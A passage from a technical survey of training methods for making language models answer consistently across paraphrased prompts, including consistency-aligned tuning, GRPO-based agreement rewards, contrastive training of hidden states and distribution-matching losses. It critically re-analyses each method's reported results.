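| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.775 | 0.830 | 0.376 | 0.410 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.401 | 0.419 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.792 | 0.811 | 0.273 | 0.281 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.759 | 0.810 | 0.328 | 0.350 |

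Consistency rose by more than 0.05 for Vicuna-7B and Llama2-13B. The other two gains, 0.012 and 0.019, are not much larger than the sampling error of about 0.01 for a test of this size. CAT also raised ROUGE-L on the unparaphrased instructions by 0.007 to 0.048, so at least part of its benefit comes from the models doing the tasks better.

The quality of the grading strongly affects ROUGE-L. With Vicuna-13B, using only the correctness check gave a ROUGE-L of 0.405, barely above the first stage's 0.401, while using both checks gave 0.419. Zhao and colleagues suggest that checking answer type makes the grades more accurate because answer type is easier to judge. When the original Vicuna-13B did the grading instead of the fine-tuned version, ROUGE-L fell to 0.388, which is worse than skipping CAT. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not help models that grade poorly. None of these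 comparisons includes CR, so the effect of the grading on consistency is unknown.

Zhao and colleagues also compared responses by hand, using the same scale of 0 to 2. After CAT, 27% of Vicuna-13B's responses differed from those of the first-stage model. Among the differing responses they examined, CAT's was better in 31% of cases, equally good in 60% and worse in 9%. Across all responses, that means about 8% got better and 2% got worse. Against the original Vicuna-13B, 83% of responses differed, and CAT's was better in 48% of the comparisons and worse in 8%. In these comparisons, 44% of CAT's responses were fully correct, compared with 14% of the original model's. The researchers did the scoring themselves and don't mention hiding which model wrote which response.

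### The comparison with GPT-4

The paper also reports that Vicuna-13B scored higher than GPT-4 after both stages, with a CR of 0.839 against 0.830. This difference is smaller than the sampling error, and different results on a few of the 56 tasks could reverse the order. GPT-4 also wrote the test phrasings and judged whether responses, including its own, agreed, and it is hard to tell which model this favors.

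Vicuna had also trained on 700 tasks from the same collection, whose reference answers are often a single label or a short phrase, while GPT-4 was given only the instruction. Short, uniform replies have fewer ways to differ. On the original instructions, the two models had almost identical ROUGE-L scores (0.442 for Vicuna and 0.441 for GPT-4). The results still show that fine-tuning can bring a model with 13 billion parameters to about GPT-4's level of consistency on one family of tasks.

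### Labels and agreement

Zhao and colleagues present CAT as needing no human preferences and no separate reward model, but it does need labels, because the grading prompt contains the correct answer. On a task with fixed answers, the model only has to check whether two short strings match, which an ordinary program could do. The model's judgment matters more on open-ended tasks such as summarizing. The first stage already requires the same labels, so grading needs no extra labeling, but CAT can't learn from unlabeled instructions.

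Despite its name, CAT's loss doesn't measure whether two responses agree. The model grades each response separately, and two responses with a reward of 2 never form a pair, however different they are. CAT increases consistency by pushing the responses under every phrasing toward correct ones, which must agree when a task has only one correct answer. On an open-ended task, the grading prompt allows any fluent, plausible response, so ten phrasings could produce ten different summaries with zero loss.

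### Reinforcement learning with varied templates

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own graded responses, but the model keeps writing new ones as it improves. CAT collects its responses once, before training. Most of the work on phrasing uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program gives each a reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

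$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage A_i more probable and the others less probable. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, the group has no effect.

*PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varies the template during this kind of training. For each mathematics problem, it draws a template at random from a pool of 13, or 35 for one model. Depending on the template, the model is told to reason in free form, to put its reasoning and answer in separate tags, or to check its work explicitly. The reward has one part for a correct answer and another for following the template's format. Responses are compared within a group that shares a template, which keeps the comparison fair, and each update combines groups with different templates.

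Lu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 8,523 competition problems. DAPO is the most relevant baseline because PrAg-PO adopts its main changes to GRPO. Averaged over five benchmarks, PrAg-PO scored 45.2%, 58.2% and 56.2% for the three models, compared with 44.1%, 54.4% and 53.9% for DAPO. The test used one default template, so training with varied templates helped even when the test template stayed the same. The reported scores come from the checkpoints that did best on these same benchmarks, which slightly favors PrAg-PO because its runs lasted longer before accuracy collapsed and so gave more checkpoints to choose from.

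The format reward was necessary. Without it, the model ignored the templates' instructions and always reasoned in free form, and its accuracy collapsed after about 1,500 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained with the reward had similar accuracy under different templates, but that test has no DAPO-trained model for comparison and doesn't track the answers to individual problems. Like CAT, PrAg-PO has no reward for giving the same answer under two templates.

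### Rewarding agreement directly

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) does include such a reward. The paper concerns systems that retrieve documents and write an answer from them. During training, the model writes g responses to each of n paraphrases of a question, and the reward for a response is its average similarity to the responses under the other paraphrases:

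$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

The j-th response to paraphrase i is o_ij, and sim is BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share. With six paraphrases and four responses to each, every response can be compared with the 20 responses to the other paraphrases. The program samples three of them, which reduces the number of comparisons per question from 480 to 72.

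The paper also tested CAT on questions that need answers of several sentences. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Another model judged whether answers were accurate and whether answers to different paraphrases contained the same core information. In the consistency test, all paraphrases of a question came with the same documents. The SFT row gives results for training on paraphrased questions with reference answers, which is essentially CAT's first stage.

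| Training | ELI5, accuracy | ELI5, consistency | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% | 74.2% | 61.0% | 68.2% |
| SFT on paraphrases | 51.0% | 41.7% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| CAT | 58.1% | 50.9% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| Agreement reward | 78.0% | 80.8% | 59.0% | 75.5% |

CAT made the model less consistent than it was without any training. The drop seems to come from CAT's first stage, which trains the model to imitate one reference answer when many would be acceptable. On ELI5, that stage lowered consistency from 74.2% to 41.7%. The second stage, which trains on rankings, apparently helped, since CAT did better than SFT on both datasets, but it recovered only part of the loss on ELI5. These results come from a single adaptation of CAT by a competing team, but they fit the concern about open-ended tasks.

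The agreement reward used no reference answers here and gave the most consistent results. Accuracy fell slightly on Natural Questions, and the four-point gain on ELI5 could be due to chance. Most of the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests only about 100 test questions. The training responses were limited to 64 tokens, and a model that learns to answer briefly has fewer chances to contradict itself.

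Another experiment uses Qwen-2.5-3B to compare the rewards on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. Documents were retrieved separately for each paraphrase.

| Reward | Answer matches exactly | Response contains the answer | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
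| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding agreement raised consistency more than rewarding accuracy did, and the two together worked best. The paper finds that rewarding agreement alone also improved accuracy, which it attributes to made-up answers being less likely than correct ones to recur across paraphrases. But most of this gain probably came from the model learning to give the answer without extra words, since exact matches rose by 9.5 points while the share of responses that contained the answer rose by only one point.

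The paper adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model, to keep the model from collapsing into one fixed reply when there is no accuracy reward. It also checks for this collapse by training on one dataset and testing on the other. A model trained on Natural Questions kept its 74.0% accuracy on ELI5, and its consistency rose from 74.2% to 77.6%. A fixed reply learned from one dataset would probably have lowered accuracy on the other. The paper acknowledges that training can still make a model consistently wrong on some questions, and that users may find such answers more trustworthy.

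*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement across phrasings in place of labels for math problems. The model answers a problem and a rephrased version of it several times each, and the most common answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the most common answer is 12 for the original and 15 for the rephrased version, responses to the original earn a reward only if they answer 15, and responses to the rephrased version only if they answer 12. An answer that is the most common under just one phrasing therefore earns no reward under that phrasing. If each version supplied its own pseudo-label, the model could settle on a wrong answer and keep reinforcing it.

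With this exchange, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 81.2% on a test of 500 competition problems, compared with 79.8% for majority voting on a single version and 82.6% for training with the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 93.7%, compared with 89.8% for majority voting and 87.3% for training with the correct answers. These accuracy figures show that agreement across phrasings is a useful training signal, but they don't measure how much more consistent the model became.

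It matters which measure of agreement the training rewards. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) reward a small Llama model for answering equivalent prompts with responses of similar entropy, a measure of how much information a text carries. Two responses can have the same entropy and still recommend different jobs.

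### When an agreement bonus adds nothing

A reward for agreement may be redundant if a question has one correct answer and the program has access to it. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on yes-or-no questions about the order of people in a line or ranking. The same facts appeared in several versions, such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy". A correct answer earned 1 point, plus a bonus for agreeing with the answers to the other versions. On 12 kinds of relation absent from the training data, the share of question pairs with matching answers rose from 60.0% to 83.5%.

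The bonus did not contribute to that improvement. GRPO compared only the four responses to a single version, and each was either right or wrong, so there were two possible rewards. If three responses are right and there is no bonus, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 0.58 for the right answers and −1.73 for the wrong one. If the bonus raises the reward for a right answer to 1.05, the mean and the standard deviation both grow by 5%, so the advantages stay the same. BLEU avoids this problem because it gives many different values within a group.

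Jiang and Zhai then put the responses to all versions into one group so that the agreement bonus could have an effect. The bonus raised agreement by 1.8 points in one training run and 0.2 in another, but changing only the random seed moved the result by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The majority answer to the yes-or-no questions was almost always correct, so rewarding agreement trained the model toward nearly the same answers as rewarding correctness. On TriviaQA, by contrast, adding agreement to an accuracy reward raised consistency by 6.8 points, but free-text answers can differ in more ways than yes-or-no answers, and that experiment compares single runs on a small test.

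Training for correctness also left the model quite sensitive to wording. On questions about who stands in front of or behind whom, Jiang and Zhai asked the original question twice to measure random variation. Before training, the answers agreed 64.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 57.3% when the facts were reworded. After training, the figures were 93.7% and 73.3%. Both rates rose, but the gap between them grew from 7.5 to 20.4 points.

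## Contrastive training of hidden states

Contrastive training acts on a model's hidden states instead of grading its responses. It pulls together the states for two phrasings of the same request and pushes apart the states for different requests. In Liu and Chu's experiment, forcing the states of equivalent prompts to match reduced sensitivity to phrasing, which gives some reason to expect contrastive training to help. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that the paraphrases a model handles worst tend to be unusually far from the original prompt in the model's hidden space.

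The main method of this kind is *CoIN*, which Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*.

### Positive pairs and hard negatives

CoIN compares complete examples, each made up of an instruction, an input and the expected answer. For instance:

| | Instruction | Input | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Is this sentence grammatical? | The dog is asleep. | Yes |
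| Positive | Does this sentence follow the rules of grammar? | The dog is asleep. | Yes |
| Negative | Is this sentence grammatical? | The dog are asleep. | No |

The positive example rephrases the original instruction but keeps its input and answer, while the negative example keeps the phrasing but changes the input and answer. If a model's hidden states mostly reflect wording, the original's hidden state will be closer to the negative's than to the positive's, which is what training is meant to correct.

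Yan and colleagues call such negatives hard. When they instead used examples from other tasks as negatives, the contrastive loss fell quickly but robustness improved little. Models already represent different tasks by quite different hidden states before this training begins, so they can reduce the loss without changing how they treat paraphrases.

### The contrastive loss

For one original example, the loss is

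$$L_{\mathrm{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h, h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states of the original, the positive and the negatives. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss, and Yan and colleagues set it to 0.05.

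Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.9 to the positive and 0.8 to a single negative. Dividing by 0.05 gives 18 and 16, so

$$L_{\mathrm{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{18}}{e^{18} + e^{16}} = \log(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.127$$

If the two similarities were equal, the loss would be 0.693. With a temperature of 1, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 0.644, so telling the two apart would barely lower the loss. Adding more negatives raises the loss, and ten of them at 0.8 would bring it to 0.856.

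The loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. Similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 also give a loss of 0.127, even though the two phrasings would then have very different hidden states. The loss therefore trains the model to place a paraphrase closer than a negative, which is a weaker requirement than giving both phrasings the same state. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, while the distance in Liu and Chu's bound does.

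### Known tasks in new wordings

Yan and colleagues started from Alpaca, an early open model from Stanford that already followed instructions. They took 52,002 examples from 25 datasets with fixed answers in FLAN, a collection of public datasets with ten handwritten templates each. They built each example's positive with a second template from the same dataset. For comparison, they trained Alpaca on the same data with only the ordinary SFT loss, which they call continual instruction tuning, so any difference between the two models should come from the contrastive loss or from chance.

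The test uses up to 300 instances from each of ten datasets in GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. Three of the ten are versions of MNLI. Each dataset has six clean instructions from the benchmark now called PromptRobust, and six more at each of four levels of alteration. Character-level changes introduce misspellings, word-level changes substitute similar words, and sentence-level changes append a string of ten random letters and digits. Paraphrase-level instructions imitate how speakers of six other languages might phrase the request. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data.

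| Instructions | Alpaca | Continued tuning | CoIN | Gain over continued tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 52.0% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Character | 46.3% | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
| Word | 45.0% | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| Sentence | 50.4% | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 52.7% | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

The gains average 2.9 points, although Yan and colleagues' abstract gives 2.5. Their breakdown by task type also averages 2.9 when each type is weighted by its number of datasets, so 2.9 is probably correct.

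CoIN raised scores least on paraphrased instructions, even though paraphrasing was the only kind of variation in the training data. Continued tuning on several templates had already solved much of this problem, leaving paraphrased instructions only 1.3 points below clean ones, compared with 6.1 points for instructions with substituted words. With CoIN, the 1.3-point gap grew slightly to 1.7. The clean instructions were also new to the model, so the benefit for a user who words a familiar task in a new way, without typing errors, was between 1.5 points (the gain on paraphrased instructions) and 1.9 points (the gain on clean ones).

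All ten tasks appeared in training. Yan and colleagues chose this setting to separate the effect of new wording from that of new tasks, so the experiment does not show whether CoIN helps with unfamiliar tasks.

The gains also varied by task. Accuracy rose by 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognizing paraphrases, but by only 1.4 on sentiment and 1.7 on inference between sentences. Yan and colleagues suggest that recognizing paraphrases benefits directly from a loss that groups texts by meaning. With misspelled instructions, accuracy on one paraphrase dataset, MRPC, rose from 52.1% to 72.4%, which accounts for over half of the average gain. Some of that rise may be chance, because the model also scored 63.3% on MRPC in a run where the contrastive loss was too weak to affect average accuracy.

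Yan and colleagues report that CoIN lowered the standard deviation of accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the level. Those figures seem to pool scores from all ten datasets, so they mostly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. With misspelled instructions, the pooled deviation for CoIN is 9.8 points, but the deviation within most datasets is below 5. The breakdown by task is more informative. The deviation fell from 11.0 to 5.9 points on recognizing paraphrases and from 9.2 to 3.9 on grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 on inference, which makes up six of the ten datasets. Yan and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers to individual questions agree.

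### How much weight the loss gets

CoIN adds the contrastive loss to the ordinary SFT loss. The printed formula is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \max\left(\lambda, \frac{L_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{L_{\mathrm{ctr}}}\right) L_{\mathrm{ctr}}$$

The ratio scales the contrastive loss to the size of the SFT loss. Training treats this ratio as a constant, so the model can't lower the total loss by changing it. Yan and colleagues set λ to 1,000 and describe it as an upper bound on the weight, but taking a maximum makes λ a lower bound.

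If the SFT loss is 0.5 and the contrastive loss is 0.127, their ratio is 3.9. Using the smaller of 3.9 and 1,000 as the weight makes the contrastive term 0.5, the same as the SFT loss. Using the larger makes it 127, or about 250 times the SFT loss.

The paper's results for different values of λ fit a minimum:

| λ | Character | Word | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contrastive loss | 65.6% | 63.1% | 65.8% |
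| 1 | 65.2% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| 100 | 68.6% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| 1,000 | 69.4% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| 10,000 | 68.5% | 67.4% | 69.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 65.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |

With λ at 1, the model performed almost exactly as it did without the contrastive loss. If the formula took a maximum, the contrastive term would always have been at least as large as the SFT loss and should have had some effect. With λ at 100 million, the contrastive term would have made the SFT loss negligible, yet accuracy stayed near the level of continued tuning. A reimplementation should therefore use the minimum. Sadrieh does the equivalent by capping the contrastive term at the size of the SFT loss.

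Taking a minimum would also explain why very high limits hurt. Once the model separates positives from negatives well, the contrastive loss is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large. With a limit of 1,000, the contrastive term can then fade. With practically no limit, the formula keeps scaling the term up to the size of the SFT loss, and training continues to push the states apart.

Yan and colleagues chose the value 1,000 using these same test results, which slightly favors CoIN. But the choice doesn't explain the overall gain, because values of 100 and 10,000 also beat continued tuning by 2.8 to 4.3 points.

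### Reading the state after the answer

A model has a hidden state for every token, so contrastive training requires choosing which one to compare. CoIN uses the hidden state of the answer's last token. Yan and colleagues also tried combining the states of all tokens, by averaging them or taking the maximum, but got worse results.

The hidden state at the last token of the answer depends on both the question and the answer, so the loss aligns both. The positive always has the same answer as the original, and the negative always has a different one. In the grammar example, the model can therefore lower the loss by separating examples that end in "Yes" from those that end in "No", without learning that the two phrasings ask for the same thing.

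When the model is in use, its input contains no answer. It generates the first token of its reply from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the contrastive loss affects that state only indirectly. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) later found in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* that most of CoIN's separation between examples disappears at that position.

Yan and colleagues present a two-dimensional map of hidden states from 300 grammar examples as evidence that CoIN brings different wordings together. Instructions with misspellings, substituted words or random strings overlap more with the clean instructions after CoIN than after continued tuning. Paraphrased instructions still lie relatively far from the rest, which is consistent with their smaller gain in accuracy. But the map also uses the last token of the output, so it doesn't show what happens before the model answers.

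### Aligning prompts in reinforcement learning

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, apply a contrastive loss to the prompt alone. They train models to act in text-based environments, where each prompt lists a goal, an observation, an inventory and the possible actions. The same information comes in four formats: two with line breaks, in different orders, one with tags, and one in prose. After reinforcement learning on one format, a model's success rate could fall by more than 30% when the format changed.

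For each comparison, the added loss is

$$\max(0,\; d_{\mathrm{same}} - d_{\mathrm{other}} + 1)$$

where d_same is the squared distance between the hidden states for one situation in two formats, and d_other is the squared distance to a different situation. If these are 0.4 and 1.0, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero once the different situation is farther away by at least 1.

Aissi and colleagues read the hidden state at the first token of the prompt. In Flan-T5, one of their main models, an encoder processes the whole prompt at once, so the first token's state can reflect all of it. GPT-Neo, their other main model, processes text from left to right, so its first token's state can't contain information about later tokens. The experiments with GPT-Neo presumably used another position.

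The main comparison is between reinforcement learning on all four formats and reinforcement learning on one format plus the contrastive loss on all four. For household tasks, the table gives success rates on a fifth format that neither version was trained on, and similarities between hidden states for the same situation in different formats.

| Model | Success, four formats | Success, one format plus contrastive loss | Similarity, four formats | Similarity, one format plus contrastive loss |
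| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Training on all four formats hardly changed the similarities from those of the untrained models, while the contrastive loss raised them a great deal. Even with the contrastive loss, hidden states for different situations in the same format were more alike, with similarities of 0.91 to 0.99, than those for the same situation in different formats, so format still strongly influenced the hidden states.

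The contrastive version also answered more questions about its environment correctly. It scored 63% on questions about the household tasks, compared with 50% for the version trained on four formats, and 52% on questions about counting objects, compared with 25%.

These gains may not come entirely from the contrastive loss, because the version trained with it did all its reinforcement learning on one format, while the other version divided the same number of steps among four. Combining the contrastive loss with reinforcement learning on all four formats would have separated the two effects. The benefit also varied in a second environment, where the model moves around a grid. Flan-T5 780M did 3% worse there with the contrastive loss, and GPT-Neo's success rate still dropped when the prompt was in prose.

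### Editing a single layer

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, align hidden states at just one layer of a model that writes code. Their method, CREME, needs only one prompt and an altered version of it:

1. At one layer, a program replaces the hidden states of the altered prompt with those of the original. The model then finishes its code, and the program tests whether the code works. It repeats this for every layer.
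2. It selects the layer where the replacement recovers the largest share of the lost accuracy.
3. It trains one weight matrix in that layer for up to 20 steps and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

CREME's loss is the squared distance between the hidden states of the altered and original prompts, plus a smaller penalty for changes to the original prompt's hidden states. CREME uses no negative examples, although Sadrieh groups it with the contrastive methods. Instead, the penalty keeps the edit from disturbing how the model handles the original prompt.

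Liu and colleagues tested CREME with CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of Python problems. For prompts with typing errors or missing prepositions, CREME raised the average share of programs that passed their tests from 23% to 37%, compared with 69% for the original prompts. A LoRA method that aligns the average hidden state in the middle of the model reached 34%. The evaluation includes only prompts whose pass rate had dropped by at least 30 points, so it covers the worst cases, and some of those drops may have been due to chance.

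Choosing the layer carefully helped, but a randomly chosen middle layer kept about four-fifths of the benefit. Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to altered prompts is concentrated in the middle and later layers. This may be partly due to how they selected layers. When several layers tied, they took the one with the largest difference between the two prompts' hidden states, and Liu and Chu found that such differences grow with depth.

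CREME also helped least with rephrased sentences. After an edit based on one example, it recovered 16% of the accuracy lost on other rephrased prompts, compared with an average of 30% across 20 kinds of alteration. So both CREME and CoIN are better at reducing the effect of small errors in a prompt than at making a model treat a rephrased prompt like the original.

*Same Question, Different Words* instead trains a model to tolerate shifts in its hidden states. An inner loop learns a change to the hidden layers that acts like a paraphrase of the user's request, and the model then trains with that change applied. The method needs no written paraphrases, and the paper reports better average performance across different wordings.

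## Matching output distributions, with and without labels

Contrastive training changes a model's hidden states in the hope of making its answers more consistent. Several other methods instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs under two phrasings of an instruction, and train it to make those probabilities more similar. The comparison doesn't require a correct answer, so it can supplement labeled data or replace it.

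### Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method of this kind, PPCL, for voice assistants. Given the request "wake me up at five am this week", the model must name the intent (setting an alarm) and label the details, called slots ("five am" is a time and "this week" a date). The request is the input here, so PPCL deals with rewordings of the instance, not of the instruction.

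Each training request comes with an altered version. Some alterations substitute synonyms, some paraphrase the request, and some use oronyms, which are words that sound alike. Oronyms imitate the errors of speech recognition, as in "give mi moore lite" for "give me more lite". The loss has three weighted parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{original}} + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{altered}} + \lambda_3 L_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

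The first two are the ordinary SFT losses for the original and the altered request, both with the same correct intent. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average M:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{M(y)}$$

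Suppose a model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after the original request, and 0.5 and 0.5 after the altered one. The average distribution is 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergences of the two distributions from this average are 0.116 and 0.087, and their mean, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the distributions were equal, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693.

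For synonyms and oronyms, PPCL computes the divergence at each position of the output and takes the mean. A paraphrase can have a different number of words, so the positions no longer line up. PPCL then averages each output's distributions over all positions, which discards the order, and computes a single divergence between the two averages. If one output is "date, time" and the other is "time, date", both average to half "date" and half "time", so their divergence is zero even though they differ at every position.

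### How much performance PPCL recovers

The main experiment tests LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on a dataset of assistant requests called MASSIVE. Qiang and colleagues measure the relative drop in performance when the requests are altered. Replacing words with synonyms, for instance, lowered intent accuracy from 89.2% to 76.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. PPCL reduced this drop to 3.7%, recovering 73% of the loss. The table gives the average recovery over the three kinds of alteration.

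| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Altered requests | Recovered, intents | Recovered, slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence only | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 15% |
| SFT loss on altered requests | 3,000–6,000 | 46% | 49% |
| SFT loss on altered requests | 50,000 | 58% | 59% |
| Both (PPCL) | 3,000–6,000 | 59% | 69% |

Most of the recovery comes from training on altered requests with their correct labels. The divergence contributes little by itself, but adding it to this training raises recovery by 13 points for intents and 20 for slots. Using 50,000 altered requests instead raises it by 12 and 10 points. The benefit of the divergence varies a lot. With paraphrases, it raised the recovery for slots from 36% to 77% on ATIS, a set of questions about flights, but only from 29% to 30% on SNIPS, a set of commands for home assistants.

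A smaller relative drop can also come from worse performance on the original requests, and the paper doesn't report that performance after PPCL. Some of the recovered answers are also doubtful. In one of the paper's examples of success, a program paraphrased "create an alarm for today at ten am" as "set a reminder for today at ten am". The model classified the paraphrase as a calendar entry before PPCL and as an alarm afterwards. The paper counts this as a correction, but a reminder is not an alarm, so the first answer was arguably better. Qiang and colleagues tested PPCL only on intents and slots, though Sadrieh later reproduced it for a comparison on unseen tasks.

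### Aligning instructions with a soft prompt

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, apply a similar idea to instructions. They first measured how much models depend on the instructions used in training. Thirty-six graduate students in natural language processing wrote 319 new instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. Five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters answered the same questions with both the training instructions and the new ones.

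New instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. The text of the paper gives an average drop of over five points, but the five overall figures in its results table average 3.8. MMLU scores hardly changed for most models, but Alpaca-7B lost 15.7 points on classification into several categories. In a separate test on seven BIG-bench datasets, an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task.

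The two sets of instructions differ in content as well as familiarity. The familiar instructions were general, such as "Pick one category for the following text", whereas the students wrote theirs for particular BIG-bench tasks. Some of the drop may come from this difference in content.

To reduce the drop, Sun and colleagues train a *soft prompt*, a short series of vectors placed before the instruction's word vectors, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. They use GPT-4 to paraphrase instructions from the data the models were originally trained on. The loss combines the SFT loss with the KL divergence between the output distributions for a paraphrase and for the original instruction. The table shows BIG-bench accuracy for the full method and for versions that remove parts of it or train all the weights instead.

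| Further training on paraphrases | Flan-T5-3B, familiar | Flan-T5-3B, new | Alpaca-7B, familiar | Alpaca-7B, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.1% | 51.9% | 47.6% | 42.9% |
| All weights, SFT loss | 48.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% | 42.1% |
| All weights, SFT loss and KL | 47.7% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 42.8% |
| Soft prompt, SFT loss | 55.9% | 52.1% | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| Soft prompt, SFT loss and KL | 55.9% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 46.6% |

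With the full method, the gap between familiar and new instructions shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. On MMLU, accuracy with new instructions rose by 0.4 points for Flan-T5 and 2.1 for Alpaca. These modest gains came almost entirely from the KL term, the reverse of what happened with PPCL. The likely reason is that both models had already trained on these examples, so repeating the correct answers taught them little.

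Training all the weights made both models worse on BIG-bench. Training on only about 1,000 sampled tasks or examples may have displaced some of what the models had learned from much larger collections. The paper mentions only one learning rate, 0.0005, and a rate that suits a few added vectors may be too high for a whole model. The KL term failed with ordinary fine-tuning here, but the comparison doesn't show that it would also fail with more data or a lower learning rate.

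### Swarm distillation

PPCL and the soft prompt both use correct answers. If a model only has to agree with itself, unlabeled inputs are enough. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, call their version of this *swarm distillation*. For an unlabeled input x, a program draws two templates, i and j, and the model's probabilities under i become the training target under j:

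$$L = -\sum_y q_i(y \mid x) \log p_j(y \mid x)$$

Here q_i and p_j are the model's probabilities for label y under templates i and j. Training treats q_i as a constant, so only p_j is trained to match the other. Over many draws, each template serves as both teacher (i) and student (j).

Here too, the model may collapse into one fixed answer. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues use a very small LoRA adapter (rank 1), which limits how far the model can drift. They also save the model at intervals and track Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. When one label takes over, the agreement expected by chance rises and kappa falls, so they keep the version saved just before kappa starts to fall steadily.

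The method was tested on T0-3B, an open model that had not trained on any of the 11 test datasets. The model's probabilities were averaged over all templates to get one answer per question. Accuracy rose on nine datasets. The largest gain, from 64.6% to 75.2%, was on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A control that trained the model on each template using only that template's own output did worse on nine datasets, so training across templates matters. Ten unlabeled examples were enough for a clear improvement on two datasets. Ten examples without answers can hardly teach a model new facts, so the method presumably helps it use knowledge it already has.

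On WSC, where the model decides what a pronoun refers to, consistency (measured by kappa) rose from 0.26 to 0.46, but accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. An intermediate version was better than the original model, but picking it out required knowing the correct answers, and the method is supposed to work without them.

Hejabi and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain such failures. If a template learns from all K templates equally, its total loss differs only by a constant from the loss for learning from their average:

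$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(q_i \,\|\, p_j) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar{q} \,\|\, p_j) + \text{constant}$$

where q̄ is the average of the K distributions. Every phrasing therefore moves toward the same average, whether or not the phrasings behind it are any good.

Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and a model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05 across five phrasings. The two confidently wrong answers pull the average down to 0.38, so if the model learns to give that average for every phrasing, it always answers "no". Agreement rises from 40% of pairs to 100%, but the share of phrasings answered correctly falls from 60% to zero.

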